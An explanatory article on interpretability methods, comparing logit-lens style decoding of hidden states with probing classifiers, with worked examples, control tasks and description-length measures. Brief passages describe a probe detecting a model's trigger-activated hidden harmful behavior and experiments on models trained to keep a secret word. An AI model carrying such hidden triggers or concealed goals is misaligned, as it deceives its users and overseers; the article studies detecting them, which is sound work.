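# Decoding hidden states into open vocabulary compared with classifier probing: what each can reveal and where each misleads

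## What is a hidden state, and what are the two ways of reading it?

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a language model holds for one piece of text at one stage of its computation. Users see only the output text, and much of what the model computed along the way may leave no trace in it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, therefore try to read hidden states directly, in two main ways.

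The older way is to train a small model, called a probing classifier or probe, on labelled hidden states to predict a property chosen beforehand, such as whether a noun is plural. The newer way, open-vocabulary decoding, turns a hidden state into words without a preset list of answers. Depending on the technique, it produces either a probability for every entry in the model's vocabulary or a passage of free text. With both methods, the most common error is to read some information out of a hidden state and conclude that the model relies on it, when the reading shows only that the information was present.

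### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The splits can look odd to a human reader. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,600 numbers.

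These vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that version of GPT-2. Most current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It works in one direction only: a position can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it in:

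new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, but nothing guarantees it, so a hidden state deep in the model can contain information that no later layer uses.

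A hidden state, or activation, is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. A ten-token sentence in a 48-layer model produces 480 hidden states, and a researcher has to choose which to read.

After the last layer, the model turns its final vector into a prediction using the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies each row by the vector, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get that token's score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, which makes the values positive and sum to one. The model picks the next token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. It does the same conversion at every position in the input, so there is a prediction after each token.

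### Two kinds of reading

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents nouns as singular or plural. To build a probe, she labels the nouns in a set of sentences, runs the sentences through the model, saves the nouns' hidden states at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict each label from the saved vector. The model itself does not change. If the classifier predicts the labels of new nouns well, the hidden states contain readable information about grammatical number. The probe can only output "singular" or "plural".

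Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing in language research to work from 2015 by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The word "probe" and the linear version of the method owe much to Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classification networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points in a machine without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, they trained a separate linear classifier on the output of each block of layers to predict what the picture showed. The error rate fell at almost every block, from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block.

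The best-known form of open-vocabulary decoding for language models is the logit lens, which dates from 2020 and which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The unembedding matrix normally acts on the last hidden state, but a hidden state from the middle of the model has the same length, so a researcher can multiply it by the matrix too. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the scores into a distribution. The method needs no labels or training. Researchers now use "lens" for any fixed or fitted map from an intermediate hidden state to a distribution over tokens. To get more than single tokens, some feed the hidden state to a second language model, called a verbalizer, which writes sentences about it.

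Probing requires researchers to fix the possible answers in advance, while a lens does not. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Patchscopes* that this requirement is hard to meet when there are very many classes or when nobody knows them all beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied a refined lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model followed an instruction to count to five and introspect. The tokens near the top of the readout included "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the reply, and few researchers would have thought to label data for a "halfway" probe.

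Open-vocabulary decoding is limited to answers in the form of tokens, whether or not the information fits that form. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that projecting states onto the vocabulary becomes much less accurate in early layers and often gives output that is hard to interpret. Researchers can fit a probe at any layer, to any property they can label, including properties for which the vocabulary has no single word.

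### A worked example

A model small enough to check by hand shows how far the two readings can diverge. Its hidden states have three numbers and its vocabulary has three tokens. (Real models also rescale the vector before the unembedding step; the example leaves that out.) The hidden state is

h = (2, 0.5, 3)

and the rows of the unembedding matrix are

- cat: (1, 0, 0)
- dog: (0, 1, 0)
- car: (−1, 0, 0)

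The score for "cat" is 1 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 2. The same calculation gives 0.5 for "dog" and −2 for "car". Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 1.65 and 0.14, which add up to 9.17. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.81 for "cat", 0.18 for "dog" and 0.01 for "car".

Suppose the third number tracks whether the subject of the sentence is plural, and a researcher has trained a probe to detect this. The probe has weights (0, 0, 1) and a bias, or constant term, of −1, so its score is 3 − 1 = 2. The sigmoid function, which is softmax for a yes-or-no question, converts a score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−s). Here the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the subject is plural.

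Changing only the 3 to −1 does not affect the token scores, because all three rows of the unembedding matrix have a zero in the third place. But the probe's score drops to −2, and its probability of "plural" drops to 0.12. Conversely, changing the first number from 2 to −2 changes the most likely token from "cat" to "car" without affecting the probe's output.

| Hidden state | cat | dog | car | Probe: plural |
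|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5, 3) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| (2, 0.5, −1) | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| (−2, 0.5, 3) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Someone who looked only at the token distribution would conclude that the first two states were the same, while someone who used only the plural probe would conclude that the first and third were the same.

In a real model, a property such as grammatical number need not have its own coordinate. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the entire residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status. A real probe learns weights on all the coordinates, and those weights define a direction in the space.

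A real model may not have the toy model's exact blind spot. GPT-2 has about thirty times as many tokens as its vectors have dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues note of their own lens that so many token directions may span the whole space. If they do, any change to the hidden state moves at least some scores, but the movement may be small. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with large residual streams, the rows of the unembedding matrix mostly occupied a small fraction of the available dimensions, which left the rest free for layers to store other information. A change along those other dimensions would probably shift the scores only slightly, and a researcher who inspects the ten most likely tokens could easily miss it.

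### Contained, decodable, used

Three different claims hide in the loose statement that a model "represents" something, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the hidden state contains information about a property. In information theory, this means that someone who knew the state and had unlimited means of analysing it would be less uncertain about the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) shows that a model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence cannot add information about the property, and it loses none under a mild assumption, in effect that the sentence can be recovered from its vectors. By this standard, the states of nearly any language model contain the grammar of the sentence, as does the raw text.

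The second claim is that the information is decodable, meaning that some stated method can recover it from the state. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the gap with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages contain the enemy's plans in full, yet a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from them. Their remedy is to measure information relative to a family of permitted predictors, for instance all linear classifiers:

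usable information = lowest expected loss without the state − lowest expected loss with it

The loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the correct answer, and both minima range over the permitted family only. If the family includes every possible function, the quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a restricted family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. This explains the pattern Alain and Bengio found in image networks. Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than earlier ones, but they put the information they have into a form that a linear classifier can use.

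Whether information can be decoded from a hidden state therefore depends on the method, and one method's failure to find it is poor evidence that it is absent. In the worked example, a linear probe recovers "plural" but the token distribution does not. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports a similar difference in results for copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, trained to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret. On prompts unrelated to the secret, linear probes identified the word almost perfectly from the hidden states. In some of the same conditions, a vocabulary readout of the average difference between a trained copy and the original model did little better than a shuffled baseline.

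The third claim is that the model uses the information, meaning that the information has a causal effect on later computation or on the output. The toy model shows why no reading of h can settle this. Suppose that one more layer follows h. In version A the layer adds nothing, and in version B it adds the third number to the second. With h = (2, 0.5, 3), version A outputs "cat" with probability 0.81, while version B changes the state to (2, 3.5, 3) and outputs "dog" with probability 0.81. If the third number is −1 instead, both versions output "cat", A with probability 0.81 and B with probability 0.91. Version B therefore uses the plural signal, and version A ignores it. But h is the same in both versions, so the probe gives 0.88 in both and the lens gives the same token distribution in both. The lens can also mispredict the output, since in version B it favors "cat" at h but the model outputs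 "dog".

Changing the hidden state during a run and watching the output, which is called an intervention, separated the two versions. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with a real model. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a lens reading at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. This is only a reading. To intervene, they copy the hidden state into a second run, on a prompt that asks which city the Colosseum is in, and the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. The copied state was enough, in that context, to produce the new answer.

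The literature is close to unanimous that, without a test of this sort, neither kind of reading shows that the model uses the information found in its hidden states. Belinkov writes that early probing work largely took such use for granted, although researchers train the probe separately from the model and its accuracy describes the hidden states, not what the model does with them. Barez and colleagues say the same of the logit lens, whose tokens show at most what one can recover from a state. In the secret-word experiment, Bersia and Gaintseva reject the inference from near-perfect probes that the models were thinking about "moon" while they answered questions on other subjects. Hidden states from the same trained copies appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probes may have recognised each copy by some persistent signature that goes with its word.

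Even when an intervention shows that a model uses some information, we still need to specify what the model uses it for. *Representation in large language models* (2025) summarises Harding's 2023 definition of representation as requiring that activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform a particular task. The 2025 paper describes the restriction to a task as a drawback because it makes statements about what a model represents less general. The restriction is hard to avoid in experiments on hidden states, since every intervention measures an effect on some particular output. For example, a model might well use whether a noun is singular or plural to choose between "is" and "are", but not to choose the adjective that follows.

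## How does a probing classifier work, and what can it measure?

A probing study turns a question about hidden states into a prediction problem in which every example has a known answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) is a typical example. It tests whether the hidden states of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 36 layers, can be used to predict if the code the model is about to write will work.

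### The steps of a probing study

The researcher chooses a property and collects inputs labelled for that property. For example, Di Cicco gave the model 444 programming tasks from a public benchmark, ran the code it wrote through each task's automatic tests, and labelled each task "pass" or "fail". The code passed on 40% of the tasks.

Many properties have no such test. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made their own labels to train a probe for whether a sentence is grammatical. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, which they counted as grammatical, and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words. A language model used to check 5,000 of the pairs classified about 6% of the damaged sentences as acceptable. Labels made this way are easy to produce, but some are wrong, and the probe learns from those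 too.

Next, the researcher runs the inputs through the model with its weights frozen and saves a hidden state for each input at a fixed layer and token position. Di Cicco used the last token of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. Because attention works only backward, that is the only position in the prompt that can draw on the whole task description. For a property of a single word, the natural choice is that word's position.

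The next step is to fit the classifier. Each of Di Cicco's states had 2,560 numbers, but there were only 444 tasks. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Researchers therefore penalise large weights, and often compress the vectors first, keeping only the directions along which the states vary most. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reduces vectors from 2,048 numbers to 16 this way.

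A probe is judged by its performance on examples it was not trained on. Di Cicco trained on 80% of the tasks, tested on the rest, and repeated this over 50 random splits. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "pass" task gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "fail" task. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is more informative than accuracy when one label is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B had the positive label, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been 83% accurate. That study also drew many similar states from each question's chain of reasoning, so it kept all the states from one question on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the probe could have scored well by recognising questions.

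Di Cicco's probe reached an AUC of 0.88. Belinkov points out that such a number means little without a baseline. Prompt length was the obvious alternative explanation, and a classifier given only the length reached 0.66. Di Cicco then subtracted from each of the 2,560 numbers the part that a linear fit to prompt length predicted, and the probe still reached 0.84. Length therefore explains little of the result. But the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and a probe that detected only difficulty would probably also predict success fairly well.

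Researchers usually repeat the procedure at many layers to see where the property becomes easy to decode. Choosing the layer with the best test score would inflate the reported result, so Di Cicco chose a layer using only the training portion of each split. Of the eight layers tried, layer 30 was chosen in 16 of the 50 splits and layer 29 in 13. The layers' average scores differed by only 0.005, so the study does not tie the information to any one layer.

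### Three formulas

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a bias b, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Fitting finds the weights w and the bias b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is over the N training examples, y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The plural probe in the toy model gave a probability of 0.88. The loss for that example is 0.13 if the noun is plural and 2.13 if it is singular, so confident errors add the most to the loss. With more than two labels, each label has its own weights, and softmax replaces the sigmoid.

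A simpler alternative needs no fitting. The difference-of-means probe takes

w = average h over the "yes" examples − average h over the "no" examples

and scores a new state as w · h. Barez and colleagues describe a detector of this kind that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for a model with a hidden harmful behavior, which a trigger in the prompt sets off. The contrasting examples could be as plain as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The resulting direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the behavior.

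Both kinds of probe pick up any difference between the two groups of training examples, including ones the researcher did not intend. Suppose the only plural example in the toy model is (2, 0.5, 3) and the only singular one is (−2, 0.5, −1). The difference is (4, 0, 4), which mixes the plural signal with the signal that separates "cat" from "car". The training states score 20 and −12, so the threshold halfway between them is 4. But the singular state (2, 0.5, −1) and the plural state (−2, 0.5, 3) both score exactly 4, so the probe cannot tell them apart. Adding those two states to the training set changes the difference of means to (0, 0, 4), which is the plural signal alone. Much of the work in a good probing study goes into balancing the examples like this.

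For a quantity, researchers use regression, usually ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus the same kind of penalty:

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. On new questions for Qwen2.5-7B, the probe on the best layer had an R² of 0.55, so it explained just over half the variation in success rates. A second probe, trained to predict the model's stated confidence, had an R² of 0.85. The weights of the two probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which fits the familiar finding that models' stated confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

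### Which facts suit a probe

A success rate is a good target for a probe because it is a matter of degree and the model does not normally put it into words. Structure is another. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses a design by Hewitt and Manning from 2019, which learns a matrix B such that

d(u, v) = ‖B(h_u − h_v)‖²

comes close to the number of links between the words u and v in the sentence's grammatical tree. In the phrase "the key to the cabinets", a standard tree links "key" directly to "cabinets", while "to", right beside "key", is two links away from it. A word's depth, meaning its distance from the root of the tree, is a target of the same kind. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) also studies an extension that recovers the direction and grammatical type of each link.

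A probe's results can differ from the model's own output, as they do for grammaticality. People often write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", so a model trained on what people write may assign them fairly high probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested their probe on benchmarks with human labels, and it separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than the same models' probabilities did. The probe was trained only on English, yet on Swedish sentences it reached an AUC of 0.83 with Gemma 2 9B, against 0.66 for the model's probabilities. The probabilities did better when both sentences in a pair were grammatical and one was merely implausible, which suggests that the probe had learned something closer to grammar than to general likelihood.

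Parts of speech, word endings and sentence length were among the earliest targets of probing. They remain useful for comparing layers or models, but such comparisons need a baseline. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) reports that probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives generally became more accurate in later layers after models were trained further with added material on particular parts of speech. But probes also improved in matched models that were trained further without that material. The models whose probes improved most were not the ones that did best on other tasks, so probe accuracy is a poor measure of ability.

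Probes are more accurate when they have fewer labels to choose from. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports accuracies between 0.85 and 0.98 for each inflectional feature in GPT-2 Large, using small neural networks as probes. Dictionary forms of words are far more numerous than inflectional labels, and linear probes for them had accuracies from 0.12 to 0.91, depending on the part of speech.

Probes are especially practical for yes-or-no questions that need an error rate, such as whether an answer will be correct. A labelled test set shows how often the probe misses a case and how often it raises a false alarm, and the user can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. These rates hold only for inputs like those in the test set. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, before it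 had stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the visible text. However, only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the margin of error is wide, and a language model fine-tuned to read the same text did much better than the simple features. The hidden states contained a real signal, but a good enough reader may have been able to find most of it in the text.

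### The fixed label set

A probe's labels are fixed in advance, so it assigns one to every vector, including vectors to which the distinction does not apply. The toy plural probe would return a probability of "plural" even for a comma's vector.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes for truth on statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate, which no model could have learned to be true or false. Across 16 models, probes trained on true and false statements frequently and confidently classified these statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let the probes abstain. Probes trained with "neither" as a third label did substantially better.

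The labels also come from people, not from the model. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau may not represent the statement as either true or false. The probe is still trained to label it false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot separate the classes.

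Probing requires labeled data, which also limits what researchers look for. Belinkov observes that they tend to test properties they already expect to matter and that already have annotated data, often in English.

### A worked case: what a request requires

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, asked whether a model's hidden states show what a user's request will require before the model starts to reply. They labelled each request on three yes-or-no questions:

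- Source: does it need information from outside, or is the information in the request or in the model's general knowledge?
- Transformation: does it need calculation, comparison or other processing, or only a lookup?
- World effect: does it change something, as a booking does, or only ask for information?

The combinations make eight classes. A request for the chemical element with the symbol Fe needs none of the three, while a request to find this month's bills and pay the largest needs all of them.

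The training set had 1,600 requests, 200 per class. Half were sampled from a collection built mainly from existing benchmarks. Language models wrote the other half in families of eight, one request per class, all set in the same scenario. Every topic in this half therefore appeared with every label, so a probe could not infer the label from the topic. The main test set had 920 requests drawn from new scenarios, five subject areas excluded from the scenario training data, and different benchmarks. For each question, Choo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the hidden state of the last prompt token at every layer, and chose the layer using 160 separate requests.

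For Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layers were 14, 7 and 16 of 32, but each either tied with a runner-up or beat it by one request out of 160. In Qwen 3 8B, the best layer for source was the last of 36. The choice of layer is weak evidence of where the models compute these properties.

Three baseline classifiers learned from the same requests without access to the models. The bag-of-words classifier used only which words and word pairs occurred. The second also used short character sequences, and the third used E5, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. In the percentages below, a request counts as correct only if all three labels are right, which random guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time.

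| Reader | Main test | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Probe, Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 62.3 |
| Probe, Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 60.9 |
| Probe, Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 58.2 |
| Bag of words | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and characters | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 84.1 | 37.3 |

A linear probe on Llama's hidden states can decode the labels with 94.0% accuracy before the model replies. A bag-of-words baseline reaches 83.3%, so most of the labels can be guessed from vocabulary alone. The probe on hidden states is about 11 points more accurate and makes nearly two thirds fewer errors than the baseline.

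Choo and colleagues' 220 misleading requests test what accounts for that difference. The wording of each suggests the wrong label for one of the questions. For example, one request states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and then asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request. On these requests, the accuracy of Llama's probes fell to 60.5% and that of the bag of words to 38.6%. The probes' lead doubled to about 22 points, which is good evidence that they had learned more than a list of telltale words. But they also lost a third of their accuracy, so a good part of their success on the main test probably came from surface cues, although the new requests may also have been harder in other ways.

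The drop in accuracy was uneven across the three probes. On requests designed to mislead about world effect, the probe for world effect was still right 97% of the time. The corresponding figures were 73% for source and 67% for transformation. On transformation, the bag of words got 44%, which is worse than chance. A single joint score would have hidden that only one of the three probes was robust. None of the baselines was a fine-tuned language model, so a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the probes' lead.

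Choo and colleagues also asked the models to classify the main test requests, with the definitions and four solved examples in the prompt. Llama got all three labels right 68.0% of the time, Gemma 69.5% and Qwen 59.7%, far below their probes. The paper's title refers to this gap between what a probe can decode and what the model states. But the probes learned the researchers' conventions from 1,600 labelled examples, while the prompt had only four. For Llama, the gap was 18 points on source, where the boundary depends on what counts as general knowledge, and only 1 point on world effect, where the definitions base the label on the literal verb.

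Some gaps between a probe's accuracy and the model's own come from a bias in how the model answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters was right 50% of the time on a task where a probe reached 90%. Adjusting a single number, the cutoff on the model's own answer scores, raised the model's accuracy to 81%. Adding solved examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. Choo and colleagues' prompt already contained solved examples, so it is unclear how much of their gap a similar correction would close.

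## When a probe succeeds, was the property already there?

Much of a probe's accuracy may come from its own training on thousands of labelled examples, rather than from how the language model arranges its hidden states. Even if the hidden states do separate the labels, they may do so through another property that usually accompanies the labels in the data.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn unaided. They used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the task of tagging each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison they invented a control task. They drew a tag at random for every distinct word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, so that "dog" might be an adverb throughout. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can get them right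 only by recognising the word from its hidden state and remembering its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
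| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probes beat the linear one by a tenth of a point on real tags, but they also learn about 93% of the random tags. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can memorise that much could score highly on the real tags largely by memorising each word's usual tag. The linear probe memorises a good deal too. Shrinking the multilayer probes' hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular restraint at the time, but it did not reliably help.

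Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the language model. Linear probes tagged slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may arise because word identity is easier to access there. If so, the lead isn't evidence that the first layer represents grammar better.

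The right control depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will help the model when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so the probes could have relied on position alone. One control tested this by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed it, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than a state's position in the chain.

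Another option is to keep the labels and randomize the model's weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, then trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. The AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes on the trained model, so the probes did not create whatever they detected there.

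Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks because a lookup table would solve them best, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Its method, which obtains tags by prompting the language model and uses no separate classifier, got 74% of the random tags right, only 20 points fewer than the real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers also suggests that success on random labels depends partly on the hidden states, since the same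 linear probe memorised less from the second layer. Selectivity therefore describes a probe and a set of hidden states together, and a low value is a reason for more tests, not proof that the property was missing from the hidden states.

### The data-processing argument

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the question behind control tasks, whether the hidden states encode the property or the probe has learned the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which the hidden state R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

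I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property T before seeing the hidden state R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal probe after seeing it. No real probe can do better than the ideal one, so its average loss in bits is at least H(T | R). Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is.

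The same framework then undermines the whole exercise, because it leads to the result mentioned earlier, that a sentence S and the vectors R computed from it are equally informative about the label. The data-processing inequality, which says that computation cannot add information, gives

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, the sentence can also be computed from the vectors, which gives

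I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R)

A perfect probe would therefore measure how fully an English sentence determines its grammar. It would give the same result for any model, trained or untrained, that assigns different hidden states to different sentences.

Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to predict a word's part of speech from two kinds of vectors. One came from a multilingual version of BERT, a transformer from 2018, and the other from fastText, which assigns each word one vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about part of speech was 3.61 bits. The BERT probe reduced it to 0.23 bits and the fastText probe to 0.39. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. Yet BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, because BERT's vector for a word in context determines which word it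 is, and the word determines the fastText vector. In Turkish, then, the information was in BERT's vectors, but the probe failed to find it with the training data it had.

So even a study designed to measure the amount of information ended up measuring how hard it was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and urge researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. Ease of extraction is also the basis of the best reply to their argument. A trained model cannot add grammatical information to a sentence, but it can rearrange what is there so that a simple probe can find it from few examples, and that rearrangement is a property of the model. The usable information of Xu and colleagues is one way to measure it.

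### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the probe's effort in bits. Suppose Alice has both the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.07 bits at p = 0.95. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the method also has to count the extra bits this requires.

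The online code does so by making them train the probe as they go. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state, probe trained on the earlier blocks)

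where the sum runs over all the labels after the first block.

Suppose the singular or plural labels of eight nouns are sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first two labels take 1 bit each. A probe trained on them gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two nouns, so those labels take 0.32 bits each. After retraining, it gives 0.95 for each of the last four, which take 0.07 bits each. The total is 2 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 2.94 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. If the eight labels were random, the earlier ones would not help predict the later ones. A probe could then do no better than give 0.5 every time, for a total of 8 bits, and a confident mistake would add to the total, since a correct label given a probability of 0.2 takes 2.32 bits. The code is short only if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples.

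Voita and Titov's alternative, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe. Alice sends the weights and then the labels, and weights whose exact values hardly matter take few bits. The two codes ranked the tasks alike. The table gives variational code lengths, in thousands of bits, for Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, with accuracies from an ordinary probe with two hidden layers.

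| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code, real | Code, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Encoding the 950,028 training labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits, or log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each. A probe on layer 1 cuts this to about 85,000 bits for the real tags. Its accuracy on real and random tags differs by less than 6 points, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags still take more bits. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe sizes. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of the sizes, but the real tags had the shorter code for all ten. The variational method also removes units the probe does not need. For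 layer 1 it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

A second tagging experiment compared ELMo with an untrained network. Encoding the labels took 483,000 bits with word vectors alone, 273,000 with two layers of random weights added, and 209,000 with trained layers. Roughly three quarters of the saving came from mixing in neighbouring words, which even an untrained network does. Description length measures only how regular the relation between states and labels is, so a label that closely follows some other property will also have a short code.

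### Linear and nonlinear probes

There is a good case for linear probes if ease of extraction is what matters. They memorize less, as the control tasks show. They also extract information in a way the model can, because attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the (rescaled) hidden state by a matrix. The next layer can therefore pick up anything along a single direction in one step. Pimentel and colleagues favor large probes for measuring information, but they grant that simple ones may reveal whether later parts of a system could easily use it.

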